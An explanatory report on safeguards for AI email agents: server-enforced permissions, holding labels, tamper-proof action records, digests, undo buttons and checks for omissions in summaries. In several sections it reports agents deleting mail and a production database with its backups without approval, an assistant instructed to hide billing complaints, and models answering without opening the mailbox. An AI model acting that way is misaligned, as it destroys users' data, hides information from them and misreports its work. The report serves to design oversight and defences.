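### Five parts of a quarantine that an agent needs

Designers can protect an email agent's users in a similar way by copying five parts of a quarantine. The table shows how each part would have helped with OpenClaw's deletions and the hidden topic.

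| Part | Deletions without approval | Hiding one topic |
|---|---|---|
| No permission to delete for good | Limits the damage | No help |
| Holding label with a retention period | Limits the damage | Makes the messages easier to find |
| Action record | Catches the deletions, and can stop them | Records every hidden message |
| Digest built from the record | Catches the deletions, but late | Catches the pattern, if someone reads it |
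| One-step undo | Repairs the damage | Repairs the damage |

### Permissions and the holding label

Gmail offers programs several levels of access. One of them, "gmail.modify", lets a program read, send, label, archive and trash mail, but not delete it permanently. gmcli, another command-line mail program, requests only this level. Google's servers enforce the limit, so it holds even if the model loses all its instructions.

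Yue's task needed even less, because she wanted suggestions, and an agent can make those with read-only permission. The January version of gog already had a read-only option, under which Google rejects any attempted change. If Yue had used it, compaction could still have erased her instruction, but the agent could not have deleted any of her email. After she approved a list, an ordinary program could have moved exactly the messages on it.

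A later version of gogcli requires a separate, broader permission for permanent deletion and recommends moving messages to the trash instead. It also lets users block particular commands. These changes help, but an agent that can run any command on a computer may find a way around restrictions set on that computer, so limits that the mail server enforces are safer.

An agent that lacks permission to delete messages permanently can still move them to the trash, where Gmail deletes them after 30 days. To avoid this, the agent's software can remove a message from the inbox, give it a holding label such as "Set aside by assistant" and leave it in the mailbox. After a set period, such as 30 days, an ordinary program moves the message to the trash, where it stays for another 30 days. Messages that the agent only archives don't need to expire.

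The retention period should start when the user's digest first lists a message. Otherwise, if the digest fails for a month, messages could expire before the user learns of them.

A label like this would have given Yue a single list to check. Without one, the messages the agent archived were mixed with any she had archived herself, and the ones it trashed were mixed with any she had thrown away.

### The action record

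The agent shouldn't have the password or access key to the mailbox. It should send its requests to a small ordinary program, which has the key and handles each request in the same way:

1. It records the message's sender, subject and current labels, along with the time and the action the agent wants.
2. It checks the request against fixed rules, such as whether the user has approved it.
3. It carries out the action or refuses it.
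4. It checks with the mail server that the change took effect and records the answer.

The last step matters because decisions and results can differ. In six days of ordinary use in October, Foyer, the email agent Lucca studied, called for 7 drafts and 23 tasks but created only 3 drafts and 14 tasks. Lucca doesn't explain the gap, and there may be a good reason, such as several alerts about one fault. But a log of decisions alone would have listed 13 drafts and tasks that were never created.

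Ignored mail needs different treatment, because an agent may ignore a message without sending a request. The program therefore has to get the list of new messages from the server and subtract those that the agent showed the user or acted on. The agent ignored or never evaluated the rest. If 129 messages arrived, the record has to account for all 129.

The record should also name the software that made each decision, so that someone investigating a mistake can tell whether a model or a fixed rule made it. Foyer's documentation was out of date, and Lucca discovered only by reading the code that no model was choosing the message types in use at the time. After the developer changed the system, a language model classified 102 of the 129 emails and fixed rules handled the other 27.

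The same program can stop an agent that goes wrong. A limit of 20 removals without fresh approval would have stopped OpenClaw after about a tenth of its deletions. The program should also have a stop button that works from a phone. Yue's commands to stop were text for the model to interpret, whereas a button in the program would have cut off the agent's access to the mailbox.

The default permissions for gog also let an agent create Gmail filters, which can move future messages out of the inbox. The record would then show only that the agent created the filter. The program should either refuse requests to create filters or add every message that the filter matches to the record.

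The agent must not be able to change the record or destroy the held mail. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a company's main database and all its backups, which it could also reach. An action record is safest on another machine or with another company.

Gmail also keeps its own history of changes to a mailbox, which gog can read. If that history contains a change that isn't in the record and that the user didn't make, the agent or another program has bypassed the controls.

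*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, responded to the OpenClaw incident by calling for audits that trace an agent's actions from end to end. Such an audit requires a record kept by something other than the agent. The Florida law firm that switched off its server's logs could never establish what had happened to the court's order.

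### The digest and the undo button

An ordinary program should build the digest directly from the action record. A model can add a reason to each line, such as "looks like a newsletter", but it shouldn't decide which lines appear.

The program can also list the most likely mistakes first without using a model. Lucca tested a simple rule that copies the sender's relationship to the owner, such as client or family, from another email from the same address. The rule was right 98.6 percent of the time, but it covered only 63 percent of the emails, because the rest came from senders who appeared just once. Listing ignored mail from clients and family first would help with familiar senders. It wouldn't help with the clinic's message, which comes from a new address, so new senders might need their own group.

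Hidden topics are harder to spot. Billing complaints come from many customers, so a count by sender wouldn't reveal that the assistant was hiding them. The product manager would have to notice several subject lines about billing or search the record for "billing". Messages that the assistant answered on its own should be on the list too.

Who runs the digest also matters. In the experiment by Zaman and colleagues, the hidden instruction represented the wishes of the company deploying the assistant. If that company also wrote the digest, it could leave out the same topic. The mail provider or a program under the user's control would be a better source, although an employer may control both.

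A daily digest would have been too slow for Yue. When an agent removes many messages at once, the program should immediately send a notice with one line for the whole batch.

The notice should come with an undo button. Since the program recorded each message's labels before the change, it can restore them, including which messages were unread. The user should be able to undo one action or everything the agent did that evening, and the button has to work even when the agent is switched off. It can't recall a sent reply. It also can't bring back a permanently deleted message, which is another reason not to give the agent permission to delete messages permanently.

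### Half a minute a day

Foyer's six days in October show roughly how much reading a digest would take. The agent ignored 63 of 129 emails, so a daily digest would have had 10 or 11 lines. At three seconds a line, reading it would take about half a minute a day, or just over three minutes for the whole period. By the earlier estimate, two to six of those emails needed action, so the owner would find one for every 30 to 95 seconds of reading. Adding the 13 drafts and tasks that Foyer called for but never created would bring the digest to about 13 lines a day.

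In a busier inbox, where an agent ignored 100 messages a day, checking the list would take five minutes, which few people would keep up for long. If those messages came from 25 senders, grouping them by sender would cut the time to about 75 seconds, but an important message could go unnoticed in a group.

### If people stop reading the digest

One objection is that people will soon ignore the digest. It will usually contain nothing important, and people check a system less as they come to trust it. Even Yue, whose job is to worry about misbehaving AI, trusted hers after a few weeks.

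That is probably true of many users, but much of the protection, including the permissions and the limit on removals, works even if the user never opens a digest. If the clinic phones to ask why the patient missed the appointment, the patient can also use the record to find the message, see what the agent did with it and look for others like it.

People who won't read the whole list can check a sample. Suppose 5 percent of the messages the assistant ignored needed action, and once a week the program shows the user 10 ignored messages chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the 10 needed action is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Over four weeks, the chance of seeing at least one rises to about 87 percent. The check takes half a minute a week, and within a month the user will probably learn that the assistant is missing important mail and can then tell it to ignore less.

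Checking a sample won't recover most of the individual messages, though. If nobody reads the full list, an unexpected message with a deadline in two days will probably still be missed. An agent shouldn't hide mail like that, so the program could keep in the inbox any message that mentions a date in the next week, however the model classifies it. Some advertising would also get through, since it often mentions dates.

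## Checking summaries for what they leave out

An action record helps a user find messages that the assistant archived or ignored, but it helps less when the assistant summarizes mail. A summary leaves out sentences, conditions and dates from messages it appears to cover, so there is no withheld message to put in a folder, as there is with a spam filter.

Software that checks summaries has the same difficulty. It can compare an invented statement with the source, but *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that an omission leaves no words in the summary to inspect. Text inside a message can also distort its summary, whether or not the sender intends it.

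### Three kinds of omission

A daily summary of someone's mail can leave things out in three ways:

- A message is missing. The summary covers nine of the ten new emails, and the tenth is from the clinic.
- A detail is missing from a message that the summary covers. The patient reads that the clinic has confirmed the appointment, but not that they mustn't eat beforehand.
- A source is missing because the assistant never read it. Its access to the patient's second mailbox may have expired, for example.

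A list of the messages that the summary doesn't mention would reveal only the missing message. It would leave out the email about not eating, because the summary mentions that email. A program also can't list messages from a mailbox it never opened.

Leaving a source unread usually does the most damage, since everything in it is lost until someone notices, but a missing detail is the hardest omission to spot.

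### A bot that skipped the school's app

Geoff Cox, an engineering leader in Seattle with two children at two schools, uses an AI bot to turn the schools' messages into one afternoon digest. *AI Bot Cuts School Email Volume 97% to One Daily Digest* (Cross, 2026) reports on the account Cox published on the technology site HackerNoon in October. The family received about 200 school emails between September 9 and October 21. The schools also use TalkingPoints, an app whose messages never reach email. In one sample week, it carried about 13 announcements and three conversations with teachers.

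By October 20, the bot had sent 44 digests, 40 daily and four weekly. That is about seven a week in place of 33 emails, a cut of just under 80 percent rather than the 97 percent in the headline. Five of the 44 were corrections or second versions.

On October 10, the weekly digest left out the TalkingPoints app with no sign that anything was missing. Cox then added a rule that the bot must check the app on every run and put a warning at the top of the digest if it can't. The app is likely to cause trouble because it offers no official way for a program to read it, so the bot has to use a web browser. When the browser session expires, Cox has to sign in again by hand.

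The warning can also be wrong. On October 15, the bot wrongly reported that TalkingPoints had signed it out. It now checks whether it is signed in by opening a page that only a signed-in user can reach. The fix is worthwhile because a parent who has seen several false warnings will probably ignore the next one.

Someone corrected or replaced five of the 44 digests. That isn't an omission rate because, like a count of messages rescued from a spam folder, it includes only the errors someone noticed. Cross gives no figure for details that the digests left out. To get one, Cox would have to compare the digests with the original messages. At a minute per email, checking a full week would take about half an hour, roughly the time he estimates the bot saves him each week, so he could do it once or occasionally, but not every week.

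### How often AI summaries leave something out

The most careful counts of omissions come from medicine, where AI scribes turn conversations between doctors and patients into notes for the patients' files. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The researchers wrote 40 of the consultations and took the rest from recordings or transcripts in existing research collections. An AI model proposed possible errors, two models tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. After this check, 31.3 percent of the notes had at least one error, and 15.4 percent had at least one omission. An independent clinician reviewed a random sample of 12 findings and upheld them all.

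Fox and colleagues also cite two earlier results. In one study, doctors reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18 percent. In another, 50 doctors reviewed notes containing 12,999 sentences and found omissions in 3.45 percent of the sentences in the original conversations. The second figure is a share of sentences rather than notes, so the two can't be compared directly. At that rate, if each conversation had 100 sentences and omissions fell at random, about 97 percent of notes would have at least one.

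The standard of review matters just as much. When the researchers had the same model review about a fifth of the notes again, with the same evidence but a more lenient instruction, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9.3 to 79 percent. The 15.4 percent figure therefore covers only omissions clear enough to be upheld under the stricter instruction, and a patient or doctor would probably find more.

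Conditions on what someone may do seem especially easy to lose in a summary. When OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email, she blamed compaction, the shortening of long conversations. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested compaction by inserting instructions such as "don't act until I tell you to" into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, or very roughly 75,000 words. On average, the shortened versions kept only 17 percent of the instructions.

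The researchers also recreated Yue's situation in a test inbox. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted mail without approval before the software shortened the conversation to a summary, but it did in 30 sessions afterward. The summary kept the user's instruction in only 25 sessions. By calculation from these totals, the agent deleted mail without approval in 37 percent of the sessions where the summary lost the instruction and 8 percent of those where the summary kept it.

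An email summary will probably do better than 17 percent, because the conversations were very long and the inserted instructions often had nothing to do with the rest of them. In one of the three collections, the best methods kept about 90 percent of the instructions when the conversation was a tenth as long. This is a good reason for an assistant to summarize each email thread separately instead of condensing a week's mail at once.

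### Asking a second AI to find the gap

A designer might ask another AI model whether a summary leaves anything out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on medical notes after removing one known fact. Eight versions of an AI judge separately scored the damaged note and an intact copy. They scored the damaged note lower 50 to 63 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. When the researchers had added or altered a fact instead, the judges scored the damaged note lower 79 to 94 percent of the time.

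Rewording the question barely helped. What did help was to have the AI list the facts in the original conversation and then look for each one in the note. The researchers tried two versions of this method:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt that does both steps | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| A separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |

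The second method costs more, but each of its flags names the missing fact, so a person can check the flag quickly.

Neither method gives much assurance. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 summaries, and 154 of them omit something important, the same share as in the medical notes. The single prompt would flag about 57 of those and about 52 complete ones. Of the 891 summaries that passed the check, 97 would still have an omission, or 11 percent, compared with 15 percent before the check. The real figures could be worse, because the settings that worked on the test notes had to be readjusted for notes from the commercial scribes.

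A summary is supposed to leave most things out, so the checker also needs a way to identify which facts matter. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained on summaries that clinicians wrote before AI was in wide use. The software learned which sentences in a patient's records clinicians tend to include, and it flags sentences of that kind that an AI summary doesn't cover. A check takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents. That is cheap for a hospital stay, but at the same price, someone who gets 100 emails a day would pay $3 to $13 a day to have them all checked.

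To test for omissions, Karkehabadi and colleagues change a fact in the source instead of searching the summary for it. Suppose an email gives a price of $18. The software changes it to $25 and measures how far this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. The probability falls sharply if the summary includes the $18 but changes little if it leaves the price out. In a test on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method rated the incomplete summary as more suspicious than the complete one 76 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model. The best method that only compared texts did so 64 percent of the time.

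But the software partly reacts to wording, and correcting for this lowered the result to about 60 percent. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, so the method can confirm a suspected omission but can't find one nobody thought of.

### Five substitutes for a spam folder

Since AI checks miss most omissions, the reader needs simpler aids that show where to look. Five are practical now.

The simplest check for omissions is a count. Boluda's *Resumen diario en Telegram*, a lesson in a Spanish course on managing email with AI, describes a daily mail report that ends with the number of messages included. The report is limited to 1,200 characters, so 40 messages would get an average of 30 characters each, barely enough for a subject line. The number included is useful only alongside the number received, and together they would show the reader when the mail no longer fits.

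Ordinary software should do the counting, using the commands the assistant issued. In the EmailBench tests, Singh and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each failed 71 of the 206 tasks without issuing any commands. Some of those answers may have been refusals or reports of a missing tool rather than fabrications. If an assistant wrote a summary without opening the mailbox, the count would be zero.

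A summary can also list the messages it leaves out. Code Like Girl's *I Built a Tool that Creates a Weekly Newsletter Digest* describes a design that collects a week's posts from 20 to 30 newsletters. It summarizes the seven with the highest scores for length and engagement, and lists the rest by title with links. The writer chose a fixed routine over an AI agent for now because an agent might skip some newsletters on its own.

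Gmail's AI Inbox already links each line to its source, so the reader can check the wording. Cox's published template for bots also drops any item that has no source. That rule guards well against invented items but does nothing to prevent omissions. It could even cause an omission if the bot finds a real deadline but fails to record where it came from.

Deadlines and amounts are written in regular enough formats for separate code to extract them. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) uses an ordinary software library to extract factual items from a reference summary and the AI's summary, and counts those missing from the AI's summary as omissions. An email assistant has no reference summary, so its code would have to compare the AI's summary with the original message. It could check only dates, times and sums of money to avoid flagging every missing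 number.

Wang and colleagues had good results with a similar separation, using a small AI model instead of ordinary code. The model read the user's messages one at a time and copied any lasting instruction to a list, which the system attached to the summary. The list kept 90 to 95 percent of the instructions. Much of the benefit probably comes from reading each message separately.

Ordinary code will miss "the same price as last year", and it can misread "this Friday" unless it has the date the message was written. Cox's bot made this kind of mistake on September 11, when it took a weekday from a message's text instead of its send date. Code that reads only text will also miss information in images. In job.blog's *School communication is too much, so my AI does it* (2026), a parent describes finding their name on a volunteer roster only by scrolling back to an image posted three days earlier.

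The last aid is a notice when a source fails. The job.blog parent now has an assistant that reads seven WhatsApp groups twice a day on school days and posts only when something is new, due the next school day or overdue. Cox's bot also sends nothing when nothing new has arrived. As with quarantine digests, silence could mean either that there was nothing to report or that a source failed. A line such as "All seven groups read, nothing new" would remove the ambiguity.

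Some failures don't produce an error, such as when an app loads only its oldest messages. For each source, the notice should show how many messages the program read and when the newest one arrived. At 13 announcements a week, a day with none from TalkingPoints is normal, but a week with none during term almost certainly means a fault.

The table shows which omissions each aid would reveal.

| Aid | Missing message | Missing detail | Unread source |
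|---|---|---|---|
| Count of messages received and covered | Shows how many, but not which | No | Only if it has a separate line for each source |
| List of messages not mentioned | Yes | No | No |
| Link from each line to its source | No | Yes, if the reader opens it | No |
| Dates and amounts found by code | Yes, if the message contains one | Yes, for dates and amounts | No |
| Notice of a failed source | No | No | Yes, if the program detects the failure |

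No single aid covers all three columns, and the aids are weakest at catching missing details. Unless the missing detail is a date or an amount, a reader can find it only by opening the original.

### One thread and its summary

Suppose a parent receives four emails in a thread called "Science museum trip":

| Email | What it contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Teacher, Monday, June 1 | The trip is on June 11 and costs $18. Parents must pay by June 5. The bus leaves at 8:30 a.m. |
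| 2. Teacher, Tuesday | Children who use an inhaler can go only if the school nurse has a signed medical form. |
| 3. Another parent, Tuesday | A question about whether the children need a packed lunch. |
| 4. Teacher, Wednesday | The children need a packed lunch. The bus will now leave at 7:45 a.m. |

The school has also announced in its app that the bus will leave from the back gate, but the assistant's access to the app has expired.

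On Wednesday evening, the assistant writes this summary: "The science museum trip is on June 11 and costs $18. Children need a packed lunch, and the bus leaves at 7:45 a.m."

Every word of the summary is true, and it gives the new departure time. A parent could put the trip in the calendar and think no more about it. They would then miss Friday's payment deadline, and a child who uses an inhaler couldn't go.

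| Aid | What the parent sees | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Count | "4 emails received, 2 covered" | Two emails are missing from the summary |
| List | Emails 2 and 3, with the opening words of each | The medical form |
| Links | Links to emails 1 and 4 | The payment deadline, if the parent opens email 1 |
| Dates and amounts | "June 5" and "8:30 a.m." | The payment deadline |
| Failed source | "School app: last read on May 29" | Announcements may be missing |

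The count and the list work here only because the program tracks individual emails. If it treated the thread as one item, it would report that the summary covered one thread out of one, and nothing would show that the medical form had been left out. The list also has to include each email's opening words, because all four emails have nearly the same subject line. The program should first remove any earlier messages quoted in a reply, or several entries could look identical.

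The code flags "8:30 a.m." because the summary omits it, although the teacher has since changed the time. Suppressing such false alarms would be risky, since the code would have to determine which of two times is current. It is better to show the sentence containing each date or time, so the parent can quickly dismiss the old one.

If the teacher had put the inhaler rule in email 1, neither the list nor the code would reveal it, because the summary covers email 1 and the rule contains no date or amount. The parent would have to follow the link to find it, and nothing in the summary would prompt them to. The code could also search for phrases such as "only if", "unless" and "must" and quote the sentences that contain them. This would catch the inhaler rule, but it would also pick up a lot of legal small print.

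For a thread this short, the assistant could show the emails in full. The parent would need perhaps 20 seconds to read all four, so the summary saves little time, and it leaves out two things the parent has to do. A sensible default would be to summarize only messages above a certain length, such as 150 words, and show shorter ones in full.
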